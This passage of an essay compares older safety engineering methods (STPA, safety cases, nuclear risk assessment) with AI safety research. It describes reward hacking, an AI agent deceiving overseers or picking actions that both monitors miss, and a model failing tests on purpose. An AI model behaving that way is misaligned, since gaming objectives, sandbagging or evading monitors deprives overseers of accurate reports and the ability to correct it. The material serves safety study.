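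| 3. Unsafe control actions | When would giving a command, or not giving it, create a hazard? | The computer switches off the engines in the air |
| 4. Loss scenarios | Why might the controller do this? | The legs vibrate as they unfold, the sensors report touchdown, and the computer's process model wrongly places the lander on the ground |

In the third step, the analyst considers four possibilities for every command: it never comes, it comes when it is unsafe, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. For example, an engine that never switches off after landing could tip the lander over, so the analyst can't solve the problem by removing the shutdown command. The fourth step leads to new requirements, such as ignoring the leg sensors until the lander is near the ground. The analysis doesn't require any part to fail, whereas a fault tree, an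 older method, starts from the failure of individual parts and would tend to miss this accident.

An analyst can also extend the control structure up to the managers. The Los Angeles Times reported an outside panel's estimate that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%, and Route Fifty listed inadequate software testing among the causes. Under STAMP, a budget too small for adequate testing is as much a part of the accident as the vibrating legs.

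The example is persuasive partly because we now know about the legs, which an analyst in 1998 would have had to think of unaided. The third step would at least have led someone to ask what could make the computer switch off the engines too early, but this one case doesn't show how often people who ask that question find the right answer.

### The vocabulary of AI accidents

In June 2016 researchers from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which gave AI safety much of its technical vocabulary. The paper described an accident as a case in which a designer had a certain objective in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. It set out five research problems and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the 2016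 paper a landmark.

If a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because the straight path is faster, knocking it over is a negative side effect. The robot's objective covers only cleaning, so damage to the vase doesn't affect its score. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. In reward hacking, a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess can turn off its camera, and one rewarded for cleaning up can make a mess first. Researchers also use "specification gaming" for behaviour that meets an objective as written but not as the designer intended.

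The remaining problems are how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort, how to let it experiment without causing serious harm, and how to keep it dependable in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

Reward hacking had already happened in real hardware. Amodei and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the highest-scoring ones, was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time. One successful design was instead a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. It scored well without breaking any rule, but would presumably have stopped working if someone had moved the computer. Soares and colleagues had cited the same circuit a year earlier in their paper on corrigibility.

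The 2016 paper credits other fields generously. It credits economics for Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target) and econometrics for some methods of coping with incomplete models. In a short section on related efforts, it praises engineers who had formally verified the American aircraft collision avoidance system, which means they proved mathematically that its design met its specification. A proof that the lander's software met its requirements would not have saved the lander, so the older safety work that Amodei and colleagues single out addresses a different danger from Leveson's.

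Neither Perrow nor Leveson is among the paper's 170 references. The paper acknowledges that accidents of this kind arise in "almost any engineering discipline", but that sentence cites only an essay by one of the paper's own authors. It also describes side effects and reward hacking as areas with less prior work, which was fair for machine learning in 2016 but not for engineering as a whole.

### Constraints and loopholes

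The two literatures come closest on side effects. Leveson separates a system's mission from the constraints on how the system may achieve it. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison the neighbours. Amodei and colleagues write that a designer who asks a machine to perform a task usually means "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". This is the same distinction, and in both literatures it explains how a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm. Testing a system against its specification therefore cannot show that it is safe.

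The lander's program contained an oversight that the vibrating legs happened to trigger. A learning system, by contrast, tries many behaviours and keeps those that score best, so if an unintended behaviour scores higher than the intended one, training tends to find it.

Suppose that one in 1,000 possible behaviours exploits a loophole, and that all of these score higher than honest work. A behaviour picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being an exploit. A training process that tries *n* behaviours at random and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of keeping an exploit, which is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000. Improving the search therefore makes the accident more likely, even though an engineer would normally consider a better optimiser a better component.

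The remedies also differ. NASA could correct the fault on its next lander by changing the software, but an AI developer who closes one loophole may find that further training leads to another. Amodei and colleagues describe the learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function, and suggest making the reward function an agent of its own that looks for undeserved high scores. They also suggest trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that reveal when a system is cheating, though they warn that a capable system might recognise the trap. They present these ideas as preliminary, and Leveson's account of the lander contains nothing quite like them.

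A definition in Leveson's book still fits machine learning well. Following Jaffe, she calls requirements complete if they distinguish the desired program from any undesired program that someone might design. Human programmers can usually work from incomplete requirements, because they know what the machine is for and would never write most of the undesired programs. Training a model amounts to searching among such programs without that knowledge, so a gap in the requirements that would be harmless with human programmers can become dangerous.

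Judging by dates and references, AI researchers seem to have reinvented the general lesson that meeting a specification does not make a system safe, and to have added a mechanism that system safety had not needed. This is uncertain because the missing citations prove little. An engineer can learn the distinction between a goal and a constraint without reading Leveson, and Wiener's 1960 warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose predates both Leveson and the AI researchers. But Wiener mostly offered a warning, whereas Leveson had also worked out a method for finding the missing constraints.

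### A driver who could have braked

On 7 May 2016, the month before *Concrete Problems* appeared, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) used this and other cases to check how well the earlier paper's vocabulary described real accidents. Dobbe had previously cited this workshop paper as a 2020 work.

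The car did not slow down or sound a warning, and reporters focused on its failure to tell the white side of the truck from the bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing its path, so by Leveson's definition the automation had not failed. The design relied on the driver to take over, and he could have stopped the car at any moment by braking.

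AI researchers call a system safely interruptible if people can stop it and it doesn't learn to prevent them. The Tesla met that definition, since nothing in the car resisted the driver, but he was not prepared to act. The NTSB blamed his overreliance on the automation, along with a design that let him stop paying attention for long periods. The car monitored how he used the steering wheel to check whether he was engaged, which the NTSB judged ineffective.

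Raji and Dobbe found a similar pattern in the crash of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In both accidents, people failed to use a safety mechanism that worked. Uber's safety operator had been looking at a phone. The company's managers could review how operators behaved on the road but rarely did, and the NTSB named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause.

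Researchers on corrigibility study whether a machine will let people stop it. People also have to be ready to stop it, and these crashes raise doubts about whether they will be. Wiener raised the same concern when he described an operator who has a working switch but does not know when to use it. People naturally pay less attention to a machine after watching it do well for hundreds of hours, so improving the automation can weaken the human safeguard unless designers plan for this.

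Raji and Dobbe's case against the 2016 vocabulary is incomplete. They examined only three of the vocabulary's five problems and left out robustness to new conditions, the one that best fits a vision system that fails to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. They chose cases to illustrate their argument, so the paper can't show how often accidents have causes that the vocabulary doesn't cover. Some of their examples, such as low pay for people who label data, are harms but not accidents in the 2016 paper's sense. But the Tesla case is enough to show that the vocabulary barely covers the role of the driver responsible for braking.

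### Dobbe's lessons

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, then set out what he thought AI developers should learn from the older field. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies seven lessons from Leveson's book:

1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.
2. Accidents involve the whole system of people, technology and institutions, and a simple chain of events does not explain them.
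3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand or communicate risk.
4. Operators' errors are a product of the environment in which they work.
5. Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe.
6. Systems tend to drift towards higher risk.
7. Blame gets in the way of safety.

Dobbe also lists four conditions for effective control. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and a good enough model of it. The driver in Florida had the goal and the power but, judging by the NTSB's findings, lacked an accurate model of what Autopilot could do.

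The same conditions apply to government offices. Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an automated risk classification. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes. According to Dobbe, the officials acted on illegitimate inputs, did not understand what a false accusation does to a family, and had no constraint to stop them. A more accurate classifier would have led to fewer false accusations, but it would not have given the people still accused a better way to object.

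Dobbe replied to the *International AI Safety Report* within about a week of its release in January 2025. The report states, as Leveson does, that accidents can have more complex causes than failed components. But safety analysis, one of the techniques it recommends, traces how component failures lead to hazards. In his reply, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe complains that the executive summary omits the report's passage on system safety, and that AI researchers mistake a model's reliability for safety. He argues that people can design safety only into a whole system, not into a model alone.

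He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. A hazard analysis starts from what a system is for, so a general-purpose model, which has no fixed use, is hard to analyze. But his conclusion seems too strong. An ordinary computer is also general-purpose, and Leveson herself says that software turns it into a machine for a particular job. An analyst can examine that job without proving that computers are safe in general. The same approach could work for an AI model, one use at a time, although someone would still have to deal with unplanned uses.

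### STPA for AI systems

Ideas from system safety had already begun to reach AI risk research by the time of that exchange. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a 2018 paper in which Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI. Maas argued that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are opaque and interact very quickly, and because their developers are racing one another and have goals other than safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which Dan Hendrycks co-wrote, listed Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and an introduction to STAMP in its references more than two years before the *International AI Safety Report* discussed her field.

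Hendrycks's textbook followed with a chapter on safety engineering. It covers Perrow, high reliability organisations and STAMP, and fully credits the ideas it borrows. Its reading list includes Leveson and Perrow alongside a safety policy from the AI company Anthropic. Hendrycks also warns against copying methods directly from rockets or power plants, and recommends treating AI developers, their staff and their technology as one system that needs to be safe.

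Rismani, Dobbe and Moon have since tried STPA on three very different AI systems in *From Silos to Systems* (2024): a Dutch program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian project to adjust insulin doses automatically, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The basic steps worked for all three, but the analysts had to adapt them. People disagree about which effects of an image generator count as harm, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss. An opaque model's behavior is also harder to describe than a valve's.

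Others applied the method to the most advanced models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) treats AI agents as possible controllers alongside people, teams and ordinary programs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) repeats the lesson of the lander, that a loss can still occur when every component in a control loop works properly. It adds that badly timed commands could be especially hard to prevent, because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it.

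The most detailed application concerns AI companies' use of their own models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a typical company where an AI agent writes code for internal systems. The paper assumes that the company already has safeguards, including human review and automated monitoring.

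Using STPA, Carlucci and colleagues identified one unsafe control action as an order to stop the agent that arrives too late. This can happen even if nobody makes a mistake and the stop command works as designed. The alert may wait in a queue, or the company's rules may require a discussion before anyone acts. Carlucci and colleagues mention a 30-minute delay in monitoring, during which an agent that changes something every minute would make 30 changes.

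Carlucci and colleagues used a second method to look for gaps in companies' published safety policies and in regulations. These documents named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. The companies may well have such a person without saying so, so the researchers treat the gap as a reason for more disclosure, not as proof of danger.

The third method examines how ordinary work can gradually weaken a good design. In one scenario, the agent's code enters the company's software, which the agent then uses as a guide for its next task. After some months, the tests and documents that reviewers rely on increasingly reflect the agent's judgement, including any bias it has. In another scenario, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before its code and ends up checking whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is safe.

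These scenarios are plausible, but nobody has yet observed them with this method. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, declined to rank the hazards by likelihood, and acknowledged that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. They reported two ideas they dropped, including one about an agent smuggling out data, which proved unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed.

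In 2026, a risk modeller who had worked at the UK AI Security Institute in 2024 said that a generic diagram from Leveson's book had been a starting point for some of the institute's modelling of loss of control. Government staff were therefore using Leveson's work in internal analyses, a use that would probably not show up in citation counts. The modeller asks whether each controller can sense, understand, decide and act well enough. For example, a company that deploys an AI agent senses what the agent is doing mainly through logs, so if the logs were false, the company would not know what the agent was doing. A regulator might have good information but too few staff to understand it.

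### Controlling a system that may deceive

The same account gives probably the best reason to think that the older methods suit advanced AI poorly. In Leveson's diagrams, control runs downwards from governments and companies to the machine, but a capable AI agent could act on any level above it. It could mislead the engineer who monitors it or influence the politicians who write the rules. If it takes over much of a company's research, there will be fewer employees who might notice a problem and report it. The modeller concludes that AI may turn safety engineering into something closer to security, where the designer has to expect an intelligent opponent.

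Carlucci and colleagues' method for studying how ordinary work wears down a design has a similar limit. It assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately changed its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate this assumption.

Suppose a company uses two monitors to catch an AI agent's harmful actions, and each misses 10% of them, independently of the other. If the harmful actions are accidental, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them get past both monitors. But if the agent has learned which actions fall into that 1% and chooses only those, all of them get past. The control structure and the monitors' test results are the same in both cases.

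STPA can handle part of this problem. The lander's computer received false feedback by accident, and an analyst can just as easily write a scenario in which an agent sends it on purpose. During the 2010s William Young and Leveson extended the method to cyberattacks, so system safety engineers had already considered intelligent opponents. But a cyberattacker usually starts outside the organisation, whereas a deceptive AI would already be inside the control structure, perhaps writing the code for its own monitors. The diagram also contains only the connections that the analysts know about, and a capable agent might find or create others.

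This weakens the claim that system safety already has the answer, but STPA can still help. A company that can't stop a well-behaved agent in time won't stop a deceptive one either, so the delays and missing responsibilities that STPA reveals are worth fixing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends learning from past disasters, but it lists as an open question whether STAMP will be as useful for AI as it has been elsewhere. One test would be to have one team design safeguards with STPA and another without it, then let a capable agent try to defeat both sets.

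## Safety cases: a method borrowed under its own name

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British engineers and regulators had relied on safety cases for decades when AI researchers took up the method in 2024. The researchers kept the name and said where it came from, so the borrowing is documented. It is less clear how much of the older practice they adopted.

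### From reactors to oil platforms

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case method in 1965. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) traces the term to the Health and Safety Executive, a British regulator that began work in 1975, so the practice may be older than the term.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that safety cases spread because accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt regulation by detailed design rules. Under such rules, an inspector might check that an oil platform has the required number of lifeboats, and the operator could pass without asking whether workers could reach them through smoke. A safety case requires the operator to show that workers could reach the boats, but lets the operator choose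 how to make that possible.

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that workers had probably restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. His 1990 report recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and the government made this law in 1992. Cullen later reminded companies that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes this comment, which comes from an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

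### Claims, argument and evidence

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the scope within which it holds, the objective the system must meet, the argument that it meets the objective, and the evidence. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims until each is specific enough for a test or a document to support it. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree of boxes in Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly set out in a 1999 thesis at the University of York. By 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

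Suppose a company wants to release a small AI model that writes code. The argument in this invented example follows a pattern from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), one of the two papers that did most to bring the method into AI risk research.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Customers use the model for one year, and the company keeps the model itself on its own secure servers |
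| Objective | The model does not enable anyone to shut down a hospital's computer network |
| Claim 1 | Testers have found the main ways an attacker could use the model |
| Claim 2 | A model that could help in any of these ways could also pass a set of harmless test tasks |
| Claim 3 | The model fails those tasks, even after extra training on worked solutions |
| Claim 4 | The extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it |
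| Claim 5 | No new tool or prompting technique will give the model the ability within the year |
| Evidence | The testers' report, the test scores, studies of how well extra training reveals abilities, and forecasts of new tools |

Only claim 3 is a test result. The other claims explain why the result matters, and a company that publishes only its scores leaves those claims out.

Small doubts also add up. If reviewers are 95% sure of each of the five claims, the probability that all five hold could be as low as 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75%. If the doubts are independent, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If a claim is false, the argument no longer rules out a hospital losing its network, but that does not mean the loss will happen.

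### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with another defence company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

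Nimrods had flown for 30 years, and most people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* includes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Although the inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, fire is a well-known hazard in any aircraft that carries fuel.

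In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of military safety cases more generally. They were long and obscure, the ministry routinely outsourced them, the people who operated the equipment had little say, and auditors checked only compliance with the process. He called the result "paper safety". His review had recommended renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. In December 2009 he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered and rejected risk cases.

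### Leveson's objection

Leveson's criticism applies even to safety cases written with great effort. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports their argument. They may leave out whole categories of danger, and a reviewer who checks the argument line by line may not notice what is missing.

In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae said Leveson's worry was that regulators adopt the mindset of the people who present the evidence, when they should act as opponents. Peter Ladkin asked why, in that case, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the American regulator didn't suffer badly from the same bias. Later evidence suggests that they may have. Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX's design for the regulator without dealing with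 the danger of a single faulty sensor, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. But American certification relies heavily on detailed rules, so if confirmation bias contributed to those crashes, it isn't limited to safety cases.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates than others. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a "bold statement". Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any system of regulation, so a fair test would compare similar platforms with and without safety cases.

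Habli, Alexander and Hawkins replied to the critics in a paper on whether safety cases faced a crisis. They rejected some objections as based on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accepted that confirmation bias was a credible risk. Buhl and colleagues cite their paper to show that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Such evidence would be hard to collect because serious accidents are rare.

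### The route into AI research

Assurance engineers, whose job is to justify confidence in critical systems, were working on AI long before 2024. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby each published on the assurance of AI software in 1988, when much of AI still relied on hand-written rules. An automotive team led by Simon Burton published a safety argument for machine learning in automated driving in 2017. Bloomfield and others published safety case templates for autonomous systems in 2021, and Waymo described the safety case for its self-driving cars in 2023.

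Clymer and colleagues cite none of this work on machine learning. They cite older sources instead, including a comparison of safety cases across six British industries, the standard for Goal Structuring Notation and the British nuclear regulator's assessment principles. They also cite Leveson's paper and the Nimrod Review. They clearly borrowed the method, although a wider search would have shown them that others had already adapted it to systems that learn.

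Clymer and colleagues' main addition was to sort arguments for the safety of an AI system into four types, which they illustrated with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is a baby (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for it (deference). Deference in the AI case means relying on another AI system whose judgement people have found at least as reliable as their own. They expected developers to move through these types in order as AI became more powerful. They also rated sixteen specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how strong they could be and how well they would work for very capable systems, and gave none of them full marks on all three.

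Seven months later, Buhl and colleagues drew on more of the older literature, including a Ministry of Defence standard, Kelly's work, the 2021 templates and Waymo's paper. The *International AI Safety Report* and another widely used survey of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus, then relied on these two AI papers to define safety cases. If later writers do the same, the method's British origins could disappear from AI reference lists within a few years, even though the researchers who brought it into AI research gave full credit.

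The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. It said that year that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. Its researchers and their partners have since drafted partial cases, which they call "sketches" or "templates". These cover several claims, including that a model lacks the skills for serious cyberattacks, that safeguards prevent misuse, and that monitoring stops an untrustworthy model from smuggling out data.

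Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Unlike a framework, which covers all of a company's most advanced models, a safety case covers one system. The safety case also has to justify the framework itself, for instance by explaining why a model below the company's capability limits is safe enough. In 2025 Anthropic went beyond safety case sketches and published a pilot assessment of whether its own models might sabotage its work, using inability, control and trustworthiness arguments.

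### Four questions from the engineers

The AI Safety Institute also invited advice from people who had used the method for longer. At the institute's November 2024 conference in Berkeley, Bloomfield and Rushby described how engineers justify confidence in systems such as aircraft flight controls (*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, 2024). They organised their comparison with AI around four questions.

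| Question | Aircraft and other critical systems | AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system? | The US regulator certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft | Developers assess a model without knowing where customers will use it |
| How good does it have to be? | Engineers set requirements after a systematic search for hazards | Companies concentrate on a few catastrophic scenarios without explaining how they chose them |
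| How does the danger affect development? | The most dangerous functions need different methods, not just more effort | Developers mostly adjust the model and ask testers to attack it |
| How much should we trust it? | Reviewers examine an argument and the doubts about it | Tests give little confidence because no theory connects them to behaviour in use |

Bloomfield and Rushby thought AI assurance could fail by addressing the wrong risks, lacking adequate techniques for the right ones, or failing to communicate its claims to the public. They pointed out that a minor harm can become intolerable when a popular system repeats it on a vast scale, and included unemployment and the spread of mediocre information among such harms. A safety case could probably do little about unemployment, which depends on what thousands of employers decide, but the argument about scale also applies to ordinary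 errors in medical or legal advice.

Their point about techniques matters most for the worked example. They ask how much a piece of evidence should change a reviewer's mind, and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. Suppose reviewers think a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous skill, and it then fails a test that every model without the skill fails. If a model with the skill would fail only 5% of the time, the reviewers should be 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95%, sure that this one lacks it. If a model with the skill would fail 90% of the time, because the test is poor or the model hides what it can do, they should be only 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%, sure. AI developers have the test score but usually have only a rough idea of how often a model with the skill would fail.

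Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. They recommend attaching "defeaters" to a safety case, which are explicit doubts about its claims or evidence. Its writers must then refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. In the hospital example, one defeater would be that the model recognised the test and failed on purpose. The method cannot guarantee that anyone will think of the right doubt, but it records the doubts people did consider, and later reviewers can add to them.

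They also suggest surrounding an AI model with "guards", simpler programs that check its actions and that engineers can verify thoroughly. This works when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A guard can stop an AI from raising the pressure in a chemical plant above a fixed limit, but no simple program can tell whether a long piece of advice is subtly misleading.

### What changed on the way

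AI researchers had reasons to adapt the method. Buhl and colleagues note, as Dobbe does, that opaque models with no fixed use are hard to analyse. A model's abilities can also grow after release as users find new prompting techniques and build tools around it. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch therefore allows for a year of such improvements and requires a new case once they use up that margin. Clymer and colleagues add that a model might deceive its testers by behaving well until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

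Feakins and colleagues accept that the technology is new but think AI researchers left out the core of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. Many AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. They would like a developer's case to cover choices such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

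The criticism fits Clymer and colleagues better than Buhl and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on the decision to release a system, and said only that others could adapt their framework to training decisions. Buhl and colleagues called the safety case a living document and advised developers to begin it while planning a training run. But starting earlier does not supply the missing science. Feakins and colleagues drew up their own example, which covers deceptive models and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at every stage from training to monitoring after release. Much of its evidence comes from the same young AI safety literature whose strength is in dispute.

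AI researchers who adopted safety cases also took up Leveson's and Haddon-Cave's warnings, at least in writing. Clymer and colleagues use them to argue that independent experts should write a risk case against each safety case, so that regulators hear both sides, as in a trial. The *International AI Safety Report* repeated the recommendation. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant the risk case to replace the safety case, not accompany it, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. They are right about the history, but having opponents of a safety case write a second document is still a sensible response to confirmation bias.

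Buhl and colleagues put more weight on capable reviewers, including outsiders. But the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser and still missed the fire risk. Reviewers help only if they have the time, expertise and authority to reject a bad case. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues listed all of this as work still to be done, and recommended that decision-makers not rely heavily on safety cases until it was done.

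AI safety researchers may also have reinvented a criticism of safety cases. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued that companies should publish risk reports instead, partly because arguing that a model is safe has bad effects on researchers' thinking. This closely resembles Leveson's objection and Haddon-Cave's proposed change of name. Feakins and colleagues could not tell whether Greenblatt was echoing the older debate on purpose. Clymer and colleagues thank Greenblatt for comments on their paper, which describes both criticisms, so he may well have met them there. Anthropic called its 2025 assessment of sabotage a risk report.

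## Numerical limits on risk

A safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Since the 1970s, risk analysts have often estimated how frequently an accident will happen and how many people it will kill, then compared the result with a limit that a regulator set in advance. AI companies have instead mostly set limits on what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards.

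### Event trees and fault trees

Probabilistic risk assessment works out the chance of a rare accident from smaller events whose frequency engineers know or can estimate. Its first full-scale use was in the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), often called WASH-1400 after its report number. The study combined two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an event such as a burst pipe and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

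Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor's cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then needs electric power and at least one of two pumps. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, and the power fails 1 time in 10,000. The fault tree for "emergency cooling fails" contains two possibilities, that both pumps fail or that the power does:

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

If the cooling fails, the core melts, and in 1 in 10 meltdowns the containment building releases a large amount of radioactivity. The event tree combines these figures.

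| Emergency cooling | Containment | Outcome | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | No melting | About 1 in 1,000 years |
| Fails | Holds | Core melts, small release | 0.001 × 0.0002 × 0.9, or about 1 in 5.6 million years |
| Fails | Fails | Core melts, large release | 0.001 × 0.0002 × 0.1, or 1 in 50 million years |

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the pumps fail independently. But a single cause can disable both, such as a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each pump. Analysts call this a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each pump's failures are of this kind, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, and a large release becomes roughly six times as likely.

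### The reactor study and its critics

When the study appeared, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melting. This record was too short to show that core melting was very rare. Even if each reactor had a 1% chance of melting every year, the chance of no core melting in that time would have been 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a team of about 60 people estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They expected most such accidents to kill nobody. For 100 reactors together, they put the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million, about the same as for a meteor hitting a populated area. They left it to society to judge whether this risk was acceptable.

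The charts that compared reactors with fires, plane crashes and earthquakes counted only deaths soon after an accident. The team also estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance per reactor would cause about 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades, but the charts did not include them.

Rasmussen's team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. After complaints from critics and Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. According to an NRC policy statement (1979), the group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but found their error bounds "greatly understated". The group blamed poor data, questionable statistics and common-cause failures that nobody knew how to quantify. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement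 of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

A risk estimate can be both overconfident and too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared Lewis's findings with reviews by the electricity industry's research institute and concluded that the error range was too narrow by a factor of 13, but that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high. The industry had an interest in finding that the risk had been overestimated.

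The NRC kept the method and let its staff use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. According to an NRC history, the 1975 study had already identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to a meltdown. The study's list of ways an accident could happen was therefore useful even though its probabilities were not reliable.

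### How much risk is tolerable

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first published its risk limits for nuclear power stations in response to a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a planned reactor. HSE acknowledged that many experts thought these risks too uncertain to quantify, but it believed the public should have an accurate account of them.

In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* set out the approach for hazards in general. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits, except in special circumstances. The limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both. In between, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which usually means reducing it until the cost of doing more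 would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

These limits protect individuals, but a chemical plant can pose little risk to each neighbour and still be able to kill hundreds of them at once. For such cases analysts draw a frequency–fatality (FN) curve, which gives the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE set a limit at one point on the curve for a single major industrial site: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where ministers had judged the risk from a group of industrial installations just tolerable after improvements.

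Suppose that at one plant, a fire that kills 60 people has a frequency of 1 in 6,000 a year, and a gas leak that kills 200 has a frequency of 1 in 20,000 a year. Each is within the limit on its own, but their combined frequency is 1/6,000 + 1/20,000, or about 1 in 4,600 a year, which exceeds it. An operator who assessed each accident separately would miss that the plant is over the limit.

### Extending the limit to everyone

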